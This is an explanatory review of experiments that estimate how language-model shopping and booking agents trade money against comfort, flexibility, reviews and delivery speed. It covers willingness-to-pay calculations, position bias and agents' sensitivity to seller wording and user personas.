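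## Hotel bookings: what models pay for comfort and flexibility

A refundable hotel rate lets a traveller change her plans, breakfast at the hotel spares her a walk to a café, and a central location shortens her journeys. These features usually cost extra, so an agent that books a room has to decide how much of the user's money to spend on them. Researchers have estimated how much models would pay for them by having the models choose between rooms that differ in price and several features at once.

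### Rooms in a Hong Kong hotel

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) adapts a 2015 survey of hotel guests to language models. Each hypothetical room costs between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night (about $210 to $420), has a city or harbour view, and is on the 10th, 18th or 26th floor. A room may also come with any of four extras: alcohol in the free minibar, use of a smartphone, access to the hotel's club, and a refund for cancelling at least 24 hours ahead. These features combine to make 480 different rooms, which the researchers paired at random to create 240 choices.

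The prompt resembled the one in the Antwerp group's waiting-room experiment, but the model had to answer "A" or "B" instead of "Yes" or "No". The paper's current version covers Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers set the temperature to 0 and left out the GPT-5 models because they don't allow that setting.

One room in a pair might be refundable and cost HK$2,800, while the other has club access and costs HK$2,000. A single answer therefore doesn't show which feature the model was paying for, but a logit model can separate them because the 240 pairs combine them differently. If β is the weight the logit model gives to a feature and σ is the feature's standard deviation, the willingness to pay for feature k is:

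WTP_k = −(β_k × σ_price) / (β_price × σ_k)

The formula includes standard deviations because the researchers put all the features on a common scale before fitting the model, and the standard deviations convert the result back into money. The paper omits the minus sign, but it is necessary because β_price is negative for anyone who prefers lower prices.

For GPT-4o, free cancellation has a weight of 1.96 and price has a weight of −3.12. The five prices have a standard deviation of about HK$566, and free cancellation, which half the rooms offer, has a standard deviation of 0.5. The willingness to pay for free cancellation is therefore (1.96 × 566)/(3.12 × 0.5), or about HK$711. The paper reports HK$712, and the difference is due to rounding.

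The researchers ran all 240 pairs twice, reversing the order of the two rooms the second time. The table gives the average of the two estimates, in Hong Kong dollars per night.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free cancellation | 1,425 | 730 | 421 | 122 |
| Club access | 1,701 | 1,411 | 787 | 437 |
| Harbour view | 352 | 240 | 252 | 771 |
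| Use of a smartphone | 1,273 | 378 | 159 | 164 |
| Alcohol in the minibar | 421 | 258 | 161 | 226 |
| Each floor higher | 18 | 7 | 11 | 22 |

All three models would pay far more than the guests for free cancellation and club access, and far less for a harbour view. Gemini is the closest to the guests on free cancellation, club access and the smartphone, but it would still pay more than three times as much as they would for free cancellation. Llama would pay more than HK$1,600 for club access. Room prices in the experiment differed by at most HK$1,600, so at any of those prices Llama would usually choose a room with club access over an otherwise identical room without it.

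The human figures come from a survey of more than 800 guests at one luxury hotel, according to PolyU, the Hong Kong university whose researchers led it. The researchers found that guests would pay HK$371 more for a harbour view than the hotel was charging, which implies a charge of HK$400. All three models would usually refuse to pay that, so the average guest would miss out on the HK$371 gain. If the hotel instead charged HK$400 for free cancellation, all three would be more likely than not to pay, although that is HK$278 more than it is worth to the average guest.

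Reusens and colleagues use the guests' answers as a familiar point of comparison and do not claim that a good agent would match them. Like the models, the guests chose between hypothetical rooms, and people who stay at a luxury hotel on the harbour may care more than most about the view. Adjusting for ten years of inflation raises the human figures by about 18 percent, which is too little to account for the larger differences.

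### How likely is the user to cancel?

Free cancellation is worth most to someone who is likely to use it. Suppose a room costs HK$2,400, and a user who cancels a non-refundable booking loses all of it. If she has a 5 percent chance of cancelling, a refundable rate saves her HK$120 on average, which is almost exactly what the guests would pay. Gemini's price for free cancellation would be right for a user with an 18 percent chance of cancelling, GPT-4o's for one with a 30 percent chance, and Llama's for one with a 59 percent chance.

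A cautious user might reasonably pay more for a refundable booking than it would save her on average, to protect herself from a large loss or to avoid arguing with the hotel if she falls ill. That could justify Gemini's price for many people and GPT-4o's for some. Llama's price is hard to defend because it would make sense only for someone who will probably cancel, and that person would do better to wait before booking.

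The human figure may also be too low for travellers in general. The survey covered guests of the hotel, who had presumably gone ahead with their trips, so it would have missed people whose plans had fallen through. Still, PolyU reports that few of the guests would pay the hotel's going rate for a full refund, and Revenue Hub's *PolyU Study Finds Room Attribute Preferences Key to Hotel Profit Maximisation* reports that the researchers advised hotels to charge less for free cancellation.

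It is harder to tell what the models were paying for when they chose club access, because the experiment gives a single price for the whole package. The prompt mentions both breakfast, which saves a guest the trouble of going out in the morning, and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant, which are a luxury.

### Paying for adjectives

The prompt also describes the club at greater length than the other features. When Reusens and colleagues removed the details about breakfast and cocktails and mentioned only access to the club, all three models' willingness to pay fell by almost half. This drop may be reasonable, because the shorter prompt doesn't specify what the club offers, and a club that offers breakfast is worth more than one that may offer nothing.

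In a second, more worrying test, the researchers added a passage about the harbour view that mentioned famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets over the water. Gemini's willingness to pay for the view almost doubled, while GPT-4o's and Llama's more than quadrupled. A traveller who knows what a harbour looks like would learn little from this passage. Hotels could write similar descriptions for every feature they want to charge more for, and an agent comparing dozens of listings would favour the hotels with the most enthusiastic descriptions.

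Other changes mattered less, at least for Gemini, whose estimates stayed fairly close together when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, drew a new set of pairs or raised the temperature to 0.7. Llama's estimates varied so much between paraphrases that some of its prices became negative. Quoting prices in US dollars made little difference overall, although GPT-4o's price for club access rose.

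### Students, business travellers and past bookings

A travel agent usually knows something about its user, so Reusens and colleagues tested models with two persona prompts, or descriptions of the user in the model's instructions. One described a student who wants to travel the world "as budget-friendly as possible", and the other a business traveller whose company pays for everything and who wants the stay to be as comfortable as possible. In other versions, they gave the model one or three earlier choices in which the user had taken the cheaper or the more expensive room.

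The table gives the estimated willingness to pay for free cancellation, in Hong Kong dollars.

| Information about the user | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,425 | 730 | 421 |
| Student | 414 | 370 | always took the cheapest room |
| Student who chose the cheaper room three times | 164 | 129 | always took the cheapest room |
| Business traveller | 3,604 | 1,073 | 11,609 |

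Human leisure travellers would pay HK$115 for free cancellation and business travellers HK$144, a difference of 25 percent. The models reacted far more strongly. Gemini's figure for free cancellation is HK$11,609, more than three times the price of the most expensive room, and its figure for club access is HK$92,562. These sums are not realistic forecasts of what Gemini would spend. The formula divides by the weight a model gives to price, so a weight near zero produces an enormous result.

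Ignoring the price may even be the correct response to the business persona, because if the company pays for everything and asks for comfort, the traveller loses nothing by taking the better room. The human business travellers in the survey received no such instruction, and most people with an expense account know their employer would object to some bills. The persona combines the purpose of the trip, who pays for it and a request for comfort, so the experiment does not show how much a model would spend if it knew only that the user was travelling for work.

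Gemini took the student's request just as literally, always choosing the cheapest room. That is a reasonable interpretation of "as budget-friendly as possible", but a student with uncertain plans could save money by paying a little more for a refundable rate. The experiment could not test this well because whenever prices differed, the gap was at least HK$400 (about $52). A test with gaps of HK$20 or HK$50 would show whether Gemini would ever pay for flexibility for a student.

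GPT-4o and Llama also chose the cheapest room for the student more than 95 percent of the time, which left few choices for estimating the value of anything else. For both models, the estimated prices of a harbour view and a higher floor were small and negative, and most were indistinguishable from zero.

The user's past choices also had large effects. After seeing the user choose the more expensive room three times, Llama would pay 6.4 times as much for club access as it would with no information, GPT-4o 8.5 times and Gemini about 10 times. Seeing the user choose the cheaper room three times generally lowered what the models would pay. A single, deliberately clear choice of the cheaper room also lowered what Llama and Gemini would pay, but it raised what GPT-4o would pay for every feature except the minibar, even though the choice suggests the user would pay less.

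Three bookings are weak evidence for a tenfold change. A user may have chosen the more expensive room each time because it was refundable, in which case we can infer little about clubs from her choices. The researchers also drew the three example pairs at random, so the more expensive room was not always the better one. A model shown a user paying more for a worse room might infer that she likes high prices.

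When Gemini was shown three expensive choices together with the business persona, its estimated weight on price became positive, which implies that it would favour the more expensive of two otherwise identical rooms. Reusens and colleagues suspect that it treated a high price as a sign of comfort, and they regard the estimates in this case as meaningless. Delegating to an agent that does this is dangerous, because a hotel could win the booking by raising its price.

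For the student, adding past choices made the prices more realistic. Llama's price for free cancellation fell from HK$414 to HK$164 and GPT-4o's from HK$370 to HK$129, both close to the HK$115 that human leisure travellers would pay. But GPT-4o would now pay a small amount to avoid alcohol in the minibar. A tight budget doesn't easily explain this, because the minibar is free.

### Separating position from preference

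The researchers also tested Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and a version of Anthropic's Haiku, but left these smaller models out of the main results. Some showed position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of where it is listed, and Llama 3.2 3B always took the first room. In other cases, the rooms' features explained few of the choices, or the estimates implied that the model preferred higher prices. Such answers give no meaningful estimate of willingness to pay. The prices in the first table therefore describe only models that passed this screening, and a cheap model in a real booking service might not pass it.

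Models that passed could still have position bias. The paper's estimates imply that Llama would pay HK$660 to HK$960 more for a room if it was listed first, which is more than it would pay for a harbour view. Gemini would pay HK$100 to HK$150 more. GPT-4o slightly favoured the room listed second.

*PriceBench*, which Pavel Kireyev of the London School of Economics published in September 2026, examines position bias in more detail. It tests 28 models from eight developers on 3,600 tasks built from 179 real New York hotels, with prices from $45 to $1,650 a night. Half the tasks offer two hotels and half offer three. The price, room type, cancellation terms, breakfast and review score vary each time a hotel appears. Each model completes every task twice, the second time with the options swapped.

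Swapping makes it possible to separate a preference for a hotel from a preference for its position. Suppose a model chooses hotel X 80 percent of the time when X comes first, but only 40 percent of the time when X comes second. In a logit model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing X is the sum of a preference d and a position effect c in the first case, and the difference between them in the second:

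d + c = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39

d − c = ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41

Solving these gives d = 0.49 and c = 0.90. Without the position effect, the model would choose X about 62 percent of the time, which is a moderate preference. The top position affects its choice more than that preference does.

The full model for two hotels replaces d with the differences in their price and other features:

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−(c + f(p_A) − f(p_B) + γ·(x_A − x_B))))

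Here f(p) is the effect of the price, x is the other features and γ is their weights. When the hotels swap places, the differences between them change sign but the position effect c does not, so it cannot be mistaken for a preference for one of the hotels. But if a model always picks the first hotel, its answers carry no information about d.

Five models took the earlier-listed option all or most of the time: Llama 3.2 1B in 100 percent of cases, Mistral 7B in 99.5 percent, Qwen3 0.6B in 98.5 percent, and Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B in 88.2 percent each. A booking site could sell almost any room to a user of these models by listing it first. Size alone does not explain the problem, because although all five are small open models, some smaller models did compare the hotels.

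Adding randomness did not remove the bias toward the first option. At a temperature of 0.7, four of the five models still chose it about 90 percent of the time or more. Qwen3 0.6B chose it only 52 percent of the time, but the hotels' features explained hardly any of its choices, so a developer who checked only how often it chose the first hotel could have mistaken a nearly random agent for a fair one.

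Some of the other 23 models also favored options by their position. Mistral-Nemo 12B chose the earlier option 80.7 percent of the time, just below the 85 percent at which Kireyev excluded models, while the Qwen3 models he kept tended to prefer the later one. In lists of five hotels, Mistral-Nemo chose the first 55.5 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. An agent can reduce the effect of this bias by showing the model the same options in several orders, but this only helps if the model has preferences about the hotels themselves.

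### Cheaper rooms or better reviews

One task in *PriceBench* offers a choice between a three-star hotel in Hell's Kitchen for $148, with a review score of 8.0, and a four-star hotel in nearby Times Square for $281, with a score of 8.2. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 choose the three-star hotel, while Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, chooses the four-star hotel, which costs $133 more.

Across all the two-hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 chose rooms that cost an average of $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini's choices averaged $393. Both models had the same options, so a traveller who switched from GPT-5.4 to Phi-4 Mini would spend an average of $146 more a night for the same request. She would usually get a better-reviewed hotel, but whether that is worth the extra money depends on her preferences.

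To compare price with quality, Kireyev calculated what each model would pay for one extra point on the ten-point review scale. At his reference price of $250 a night, the formula is:

WTP = (β_review / |β_ln p|) × $250

GPT-5.4's weight on the logarithm of price is −7.02, so at $250 an extra dollar lowers a room's utility by 7.02/250, or about 0.028. An extra review point raises utility by about 3.0, which is worth $107 at that rate. The equivalent figure is $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the family. Real hotels often differ by less than a point, and a tenth of a point is worth about $11, $22 and $50 for the three models, respectively.

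These prices are high by human standards. *PriceBench* compares them with published studies of hotel prices and bookings, most of which imply that people pay between nothing and $61 for a review point at the same nightly rate. Among the 20 models with reliable estimates, the lowest figure is $68 and the median is $269. The size of the gap is uncertain because the human studies used different methods and no people have tried the same tasks. The models may pay more because, unlike people, they aren't spending their own money.

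### Features that save trouble

A review score measures the quality of a stay, so GPT-5.4's $107 and Nano's $500 cannot be converted into a value per hour. Some of what guests praise, such as a quick check-in, saves time, but the score also reflects clean rooms and comfortable beds.

The *PriceBench* estimates include free cancellation and breakfast, which are more directly related to convenience. The most price-sensitive models give the most weight to review scores and star ratings, while several models in the middle of the range weigh free cancellation or breakfast about as heavily as those ratings. The paper does not convert these weights into dollars, so the Hong Kong results are clearer evidence of what models pay for flexibility.

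Location is the feature most directly connected with time. The tasks name each hotel's neighbourhood but not where the user needs to go, so an agent cannot tell whether staying in Times Square would shorten or lengthen her travel. Some indirect evidence suggests that neighbourhoods influenced the choices. Eleven models preferred all five large hotel chains to comparable independent hotels, but only seven did once the analysis accounted for neighbourhood. However, a model may favour a famous area for its prestige or because its name appears often in travel writing, rather than to save the user time.

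A small change to the tasks would show how much an agent values the user's time. Suppose two hotels are identical except that one is 20 minutes closer to the user's meeting and costs $20 more for the night. The closer hotel saves her 40 minutes on the round trip, so an agent that chooses it values her time at $30 an hour or more.

### Consistent choices and what they favour

Kireyev found that a model's capability predicts how consistently it chooses hotels, but not whether it leans towards low prices or good reviews. The table shows why the two are separate.

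| Model | Weight on the logarithm of price | Payment for one review point |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.02 | $107 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | −5.68 | $119 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −4.56 | $222 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −2.47 | $500 |
| Qwen3 4B | −1.59 | $127 |
| Phi-4 Mini | −0.76 | $1,071 |

GPT-4.1 Mini and Qwen3 4B would pay almost the same for a review point, but GPT-4.1 Mini gives both price and reviews more than three times as much weight. If two hotels were identical except that one cost 20 percent more, GPT-4.1 Mini would choose the cheaper one about 74 percent of the time and Qwen3 4B about 57 percent.

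Across 18 models with scores on a public capability index, the hotels' features tended to explain the choices of higher-scoring models better (correlation 0.63). The scores had no clear relation to how much a model would pay for a review point. This makes sense, because a capable model can read two listings accurately and apply the same standard each time, but hotel tasks with no information about the user have no correct answer, since the model can't know how much that person cares about reviews.

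The evidence for the first half of the finding is weaker than the correlation suggests. Among the open models alone, the index hardly predicted consistency, partly because most of them had similarly low scores. The comparison also includes few capable models, since the only Anthropic model is Claude Haiku 4.5 and the only Google models are the open Gemma models. The Hong Kong experiment offers some support for the first half. On a scale from 0, where the features explain none of a model's choices, to 1, where they explain all of them, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.80 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.92.

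Consistency can also harm the user. If she does not care about reviews, an agent that reliably pays extra for better-reviewed hotels will cost her more than one that chooses almost at random between the cheap and the expensive hotel. But a consistent agent's errors are easier to find, since a few dozen test bookings would reveal them.

### Why the dollar figures move

Kireyev repeated the tasks with six models while varying the prompt. One version presented the hotels as structured data (JSON) instead of text. Another told the model to book for a "value-conscious" client, and a third used chain of thought. The table shows how much the models paid for one review point in each version.

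| Model | Original | Structured data | Value-conscious client | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | $70 | $43 | $215 | $37 |
| Qwen3 4B | $128 | $203 | $150 | $56 |
| Gemma3 27B | $209 | $228 | $632 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $212 | $253 | $427 | $176 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $462 | $619 | $748 | $281 |
| Phi-4 Mini | $1,020 | no reliable estimate | $1,063 | $147 |

The payment is the weight a model gives to reviews divided by the weight it gives to price, so it rises if the first is larger or the second is smaller. When the weight on price is small, a slight change in it changes the payment a lot. For Phi-4 Mini, that weight was close to zero with structured data, which left the payment undefined. The gap between models also depends on the formula. The highest payment among the 20 models is about 16 times the lowest when the calculation uses the logarithm of the price,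 and about 31 times when it uses the price itself.

*PriceBench* concludes that the models' preferences survived the changes of format. That is true in the limited sense that the models still preferred better reviews and, with one uncertain exception, lower prices. Their ranking from thriftiest to most extravagant also changed little when only the layout changed, but it changed more with chain of thought, which moved Phi-4 Mini from by far the most extravagant of the six to less extravagant than both GPT-5.4 models.

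Oddly, every model became willing to pay more for quality when the client was described as value-conscious. A user who describes herself this way may mean that she wants to spend little, but the models apparently looked for a room that was worth its price. In the Hong Kong experiment, models were less willing to pay for free cancellation when the user was a student who asked for the cheapest possible travel. A user who wants to save money is therefore better off saying how much she is willing to spend than using the word "value".

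Chain of thought lowered the payment in all five models that used it, and it also lowered the price of an hour in the waiting room. In both experiments, models that reasoned in writing gave more weight to money and less to the user's comfort. Nobody has shown why. The extra reasoning doesn't help a user who would rather have the comfort.

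## Online shopping: price, delivery time and the agent's own search

An ordinary product page shows the delivery date and return terms alongside the price, the customer rating and the seller's marketing. If an agent reacts strongly to ratings and slogans, a late delivery or a strict return policy may have little effect on its choice.

### Two products in two browser tabs

To measure these influences, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, built ABxLab, a program that alters web pages before an agent sees them. They used it in a mock online shop, where an agent had two products open in separate tabs and had to add the "best" one to the cart. It could click, scroll and switch tabs, and it wrote out its reasoning before each action. The two products came from the same category and differed by at most 10 percentage points in customer rating and 50 percent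 in price.

In two-thirds of the trials, one product carried one of ten extra messages, such as "This product is a best seller!" The researchers tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025 on 50 pairs of products in more than 80,000 trials, and had 30 people make 1,500 choices between the same pairs.

The table gives the effect of each detail in percentage points for some of the models. An effect of 20 means that a product with this advantage had a 60% chance of being chosen, and its rival had a 40% chance.

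| Chooser | Viewed first | Higher rating | Lower price | Message in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 | 47 | 33 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2 | 49 | 34 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 62 | 25 | 13 |
| o4 Mini | 11 | 81 | 12 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 89 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| People | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 |

All but two of the 17 models significantly favoured the higher-rated product. The exceptions, GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku, reacted mainly to the order in which they viewed the products, much as some small models did with hotels. People reacted far less to every detail than the models did, and only the messages had a statistically significant effect on them.

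Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are strongly biased choosers. That is a fair description of a model that nearly always takes the first product it sees, but it is less clearly fair to call a strong response to ratings and prices a bias. The agents knew nothing about the user, so they had little else to go on. People choosing headphones may also care about colour or shape, and these differences in taste shrink the average effect of price and ratings. A good assistant that didn't know the user's taste might also take the cheaper of two similar products almost every time. The stronger objection is to the agents' reliance on customer ratings. Research cited by Cherep and colleagues found that ratings are often a poor guide to quality, so an agent that nearly always follows them is overconfident.

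Many of the agents seemed to compare ratings first and consider price only when ratings did not decide the choice. When both products had the same rating, the effect of a lower price rose from 25 to 76 points in GPT-5 and from 30 to 93 in Llama 4 Maverick. When prices were also the same, the messages had more influence. Their effect on GPT-5 rose to 53 points, so it chose the product with the favourable message about 77 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 fit the pattern less well, because its response to price fell when ratings were equal. The pairs with identical ratings were also new pairs of products, so the products themselves may explain some of the changes.

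In a further test with a wider range of price gaps, the agents favoured the cheaper product, but the size of the gap mattered surprisingly little. Making the rival product twice as expensive had only a modest effect, and once one product was clearly cheaper, further price cuts made the agents only slightly more likely to choose it.

That makes it hard to put a single price on convenience. The logit model described earlier usually treats every extra dollar the same, so an agent should choose a feature worth $3 to the user if it costs $2 but not if it costs $10. An agent that mainly registers which product is cheaper, and not by how much, may choose the feature at $10 if it would choose it at $2. The user would then pay $7 more than the feature is worth to her.

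### Free shipping and final sale

Two of the ten messages concern convenience. One says that the product qualifies for free shipping, and the other that it "cannot be returned". The return warning significantly lowered a product's chances in all three versions of the experiment. Free shipping had a significant effect at least when both ratings and prices were equal, although it saves the user money rather than time.

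The strongest message was that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review website. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" came second. With the original pairs, this offer raised a product's chances by 42 points for goods that people use up, such as chocolate and cheese, and by 37 points for durable goods, such as mirrors and video projectors. The agents hardly distinguished between the two kinds of goods, even though a second bar of chocolate is easy to use, while most buyers of a projector need only one and would have to store, sell or give away the other.

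Cherep and colleagues did not convert these effects into money, so they don't show whether an agent would pay $2 or $20 more for headphones that the user can return. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) proposes doing this by varying a product's price against a seller's message to find the point where the model is indifferent. The paper calls the result a "price equivalent" that holds for one prompt, and does not treat it as true willingness to pay. One reason for caution is earlier evidence that changing a price in a prompt can also change what a model assumes about the rest of the market. For example, a model might take a higher price for returnable headphones as a sign of better quality.

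### What a stated budget did

In the main experiment, the agents had no information about the user's preferences. Cherep and colleagues also gave six of the models a sentence about the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget" or "The user is willing to pay more for a better product". The stated preference then dominated the model's choices, and everything else had much less influence. They compare such preferences to hard rules.

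A rule of this kind can serve a user badly. Suppose one pair of headphones costs $39 with a 90 percent rating, and another costs $38 with an 80 percent rating. Someone on a tight budget might pay the extra dollar, especially if returning a faulty pair would mean a trip to the post office. An agent that treats her budget as a rule would buy the cheaper pair. In the Hong Kong hotel experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro likewise chose the cheapest room every time for a student who wanted to travel cheaply.

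The same responsiveness can protect users from sellers. When the agents read that the user did not trust expert recommendations, the persuasive messages lost nearly all their influence, while price and ratings still mattered. The messages included claims about popularity and scarcity as well as expert advice, so the statement about experts apparently led the agents to give less weight to sellers' claims in general.

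### Choosing a seller for faster delivery

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model chose between sellers on behalf of a client. The experiment used 59,375 snapshots of real Amazon listings from France, Germany and the United States. Each snapshot had several sellers of the same product, and the model saw each seller's price, customer feedback, shipping arrangements and promised delivery date. Because the product was the same, the choice depended on the seller's reputation and the terms of the sale, including delivery speed.

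The researchers first ran the experiment without giving the model a priority, then told it to choose "based on delivery speed" or "based on price". The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 Nano.

| What the model chose | No stated priority | With the matching instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest seller | 53.9% | 69.3% (speed) |
| Cheapest seller | 48.4% | 70.0% (price) |

The instructions influenced GPT-4.1 Nano's choices, but a user who asked for the fastest delivery would still have received a slower one about three times in ten. The instructions made no difference to what some of the smaller models chose.

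The way the researchers identified the fastest seller may explain part of the shortfall. Amazon often offers free delivery on one date and faster delivery to customers who order within a few hours. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to convert these promises into dates, and the agent may have read some of them differently. The failures on price are harder to excuse, but GPT-4.1 Nano is a weak model, and in ABxLab it chose the first product it viewed about 94 percent of the time. The researchers did not test a leading 2026 model, which would probably follow a simple instruction more reliably. Developers could instead use ordinary software, which can sort sellers by date or price without error once it has the data.

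Even without instructions, the agents' choices of seller differed from Amazon's. Amazon's algorithm for picking each product's default seller heavily favours products that Amazon itself sells or ships, while the agents gave more weight to price and ratings. In earlier research on the same data, people choosing between sellers departed from Amazon's default in a similar way. An agent might therefore serve a shopper better than the default does, even if it follows her instructions imperfectly.

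### The missing price of a delivery day

Khan and colleagues counted how often a model chose the fastest seller, but did not measure how much more it would pay for each day saved. A user who says that speed matters might pay $5 but not $50 to receive a parcel two days sooner, while an agent that follows the instruction literally would pay either amount.

A limited search found no 2026 experiment that directly varied a product's price against its delivery time, pickup distance or the effort of returning it, so the main evidence on how agents value time in shopping is indirect.

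As with a delayed reward, the user can do other things until a parcel arrives, and discounting over a few days is negligible. How much a delay matters depends on why she needs the item. A spare phone cable can arrive any time this month, whereas a birthday present that arrives a day late has lost much of its value. An agent given only the delivery dates cannot distinguish these cases.

Pickup distance and returns are closer to the value of time discussed earlier. Suppose a shopper can save $5 by collecting a parcel from a shop 2 km away. The round trip takes about 48 minutes on foot, so she saves about $6.25 per hour of walking. If she values her time at $20 an hour, she should have the parcel delivered, unless she was passing the shop anyway. At the same rate, a return that takes half an hour uses $10 worth of her time. If she sends back one such purchase in ten, an easy doorstep return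 is worth about $1 per purchase to her. An experiment could vary the price difference around these amounts to find where each model switches between the cheaper option and the more convenient one.

### A treat or a practical need

The way a user describes a purchase can also change how much an agent spends. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products, such as a chef's knife. The neutral prompt said only that the user needed the product. Other prompts added a sentence presenting the purchase as a pleasure, such as a small treat or a possible upgrade, or as a practical need, such as an ordinary purchase or a replacement for something that had run out. The experiment also varied price and quality, for a total of about 140,000 trials.

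Every model chose the premium product more often when the purchase sounded like a pleasure than when it sounded practical. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose it. Calling the purchase a treat instead of ordinary had the largest effect, an increase of 248 percent. Paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account had the smallest effect, an increase of 36 percent.

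Some of this is what a user would want. If she calls a purchase a treat, she is probably asking for something nicer. But under the prompt, the user would also keep any money left on the gift card, so paying by gift card gave the model little reason to spend more. Another pair of sentences placed the user either on a specialist shop's page with staff recommendations or on a comparison page sorted by price. A seller could design its pages to make an agent favour the premium product.

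A user who gives no reason for a purchase may also pay for more quality than she wants. With the neutral prompt, the models chose premium products at a rate 2.8 times closer to their rate for pleasures than to their rate for practical needs. Someone who needs a basic knife would therefore do better to say it is a routine replacement.

The researchers used a theory of human choice to examine what had changed in the models' decisions. In this theory, the value of a product is its quality *q* minus its price *p*, each multiplied by a weight:

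u = α_Q × q − α_P × p

Suppose the premium knife scores 10 points higher for quality and costs $20 more. If the buyer gives each quality point a weight of 1.5 and each dollar a weight of 1, the extra quality is worth 15 and the extra cost is 20, so the buyer takes the standard knife. The theory predicts that people who think of the knife as a pleasure will give more weight to quality and less to price. If the weight on quality rises to 2.5, the extra quality is worth 25, and the buyer takes the premium knife.

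To test this, Sun and colleagues raised the price of the premium product to as much as double and separately changed its quality. They could measure sensitivity to these changes in ten of the 12 models. In only 26 percent of the combinations of model and sentence did the language of pleasure make the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. In 12 percent, it made the model more sensitive to price and less sensitive to quality. Higher prices still always made the models less likely to choose the product, and better quality always made them more likely to choose it.

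A sentence about treats can therefore make an agent buy the premium product without consistently changing how much it will pay for a given improvement. The comparison with people is less certain because Sun and colleagues based it on theory and earlier studies rather than asking people the same questions.

Earlier purchases in a conversation had a similar effect. The researchers showed some of the open models eight shopping problems before a neutral one about a different product. The models chose the premium product 49 percent of the time when all eight examples were practical and 74 percent when all eight were for pleasure. So if a user has just asked an agent to help choose gifts and treats, the agent may then choose a more expensive vacuum cleaner.

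More capable models were not reliably less affected. Gemma 3 27B was about three times as sensitive to the descriptions as the much smaller 4B version, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were on average more sensitive than Qwen3 32B. Written reasoning increased the effect in two of the four Qwen models. All these products differed in quality, so it is still unknown whether calling something a treat would also make an agent pay for faster delivery.

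### The agent's effort and the user's

Shopping takes time as well as money, and an agent can save the user much of it. Suppose quotes for a small repair are spread evenly between $80 and $120. The expected lowest price among *n* quotes is then:

80 + 40/(n + 1)

A single quote averages $100, the lowest of three averages $90, and the lowest of ten averages about $84. If each quote takes a nine-minute phone call and a person values her time at $20 an hour, each call costs her $3. The third quote lowers the expected price by $3.33, slightly more than the call costs, but the fourth lowers it by only $2, so she should stop at three.

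An agent that can request a quote for a cent has no such reason to stop. It should continue well past ten quotes, unless the job is urgent or the user is waiting for an answer. If it accepts the first quote, its user loses most of the benefit of delegating the search, because she pays about $16 more on average than she would for the best of ten.

The agents in ABxLab showed some signs of ending their search early. Most decided quickly instead of, for example, scrolling down the page for more information. They saw only the part of the page on the screen, so a delivery date or return policy further down could not influence an agent that never scrolled. The experiment may have encouraged quick decisions, because the prompt warned against unnecessary actions and each agent could take at most ten actions.

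### Taking the first proposal

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market where language models acted for both customers and businesses. The customers' agents looked for a Mexican restaurant or a building contractor. They could search a directory, send messages, receive proposals and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

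Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two other features, such as outdoor seating. A purchase had value only if it met every requirement, and the researchers set that value at twice the average price of the items. If a meal cost $11 on average, a customer who paid $10 for what she wanted gained $22 − $10 = $12. If she wanted outdoor seating and the restaurant had none, she lost the $10. The formula subtracted nothing for time or messages, so an ideal agent would have made as many enquiries as it needed.

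When the agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of search results lowered performance further. As the list of restaurants grew from three results to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates its ability.

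Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on a long list. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more, but this did not improve its results. The models were also bad at comparing the replies they received. They chose the first proposal to arrive 60 to 100 percent of the time and hardly ever chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first in some versions of the test. The paper's abstract gives the advantage of replying first as 10- to 30-fold, but the smallest advantage was 4.5-fold, when GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors and chose the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent.

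The more likely explanation for this is that agents in the simulated market stopped as soon as they had an acceptable offer, not that they generally prefer whatever comes first. Bansal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. In a separate test with three identical businesses in a list of search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. In ABxLab, where the agents could look at both products before deciding, most models with a clear order effect favoured the product they viewed second when ratings and prices were equal.

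Taking the first proposal does the user no harm if later ones are no better. But the researchers suspect that this habit helps explain why longer lists led to worse purchases. An agent with more results contacts more unsuitable businesses, and one of these may reply first. The habit would also change how businesses compete, because a restaurant could gain more by replying faster than by lowering its prices or improving its food.

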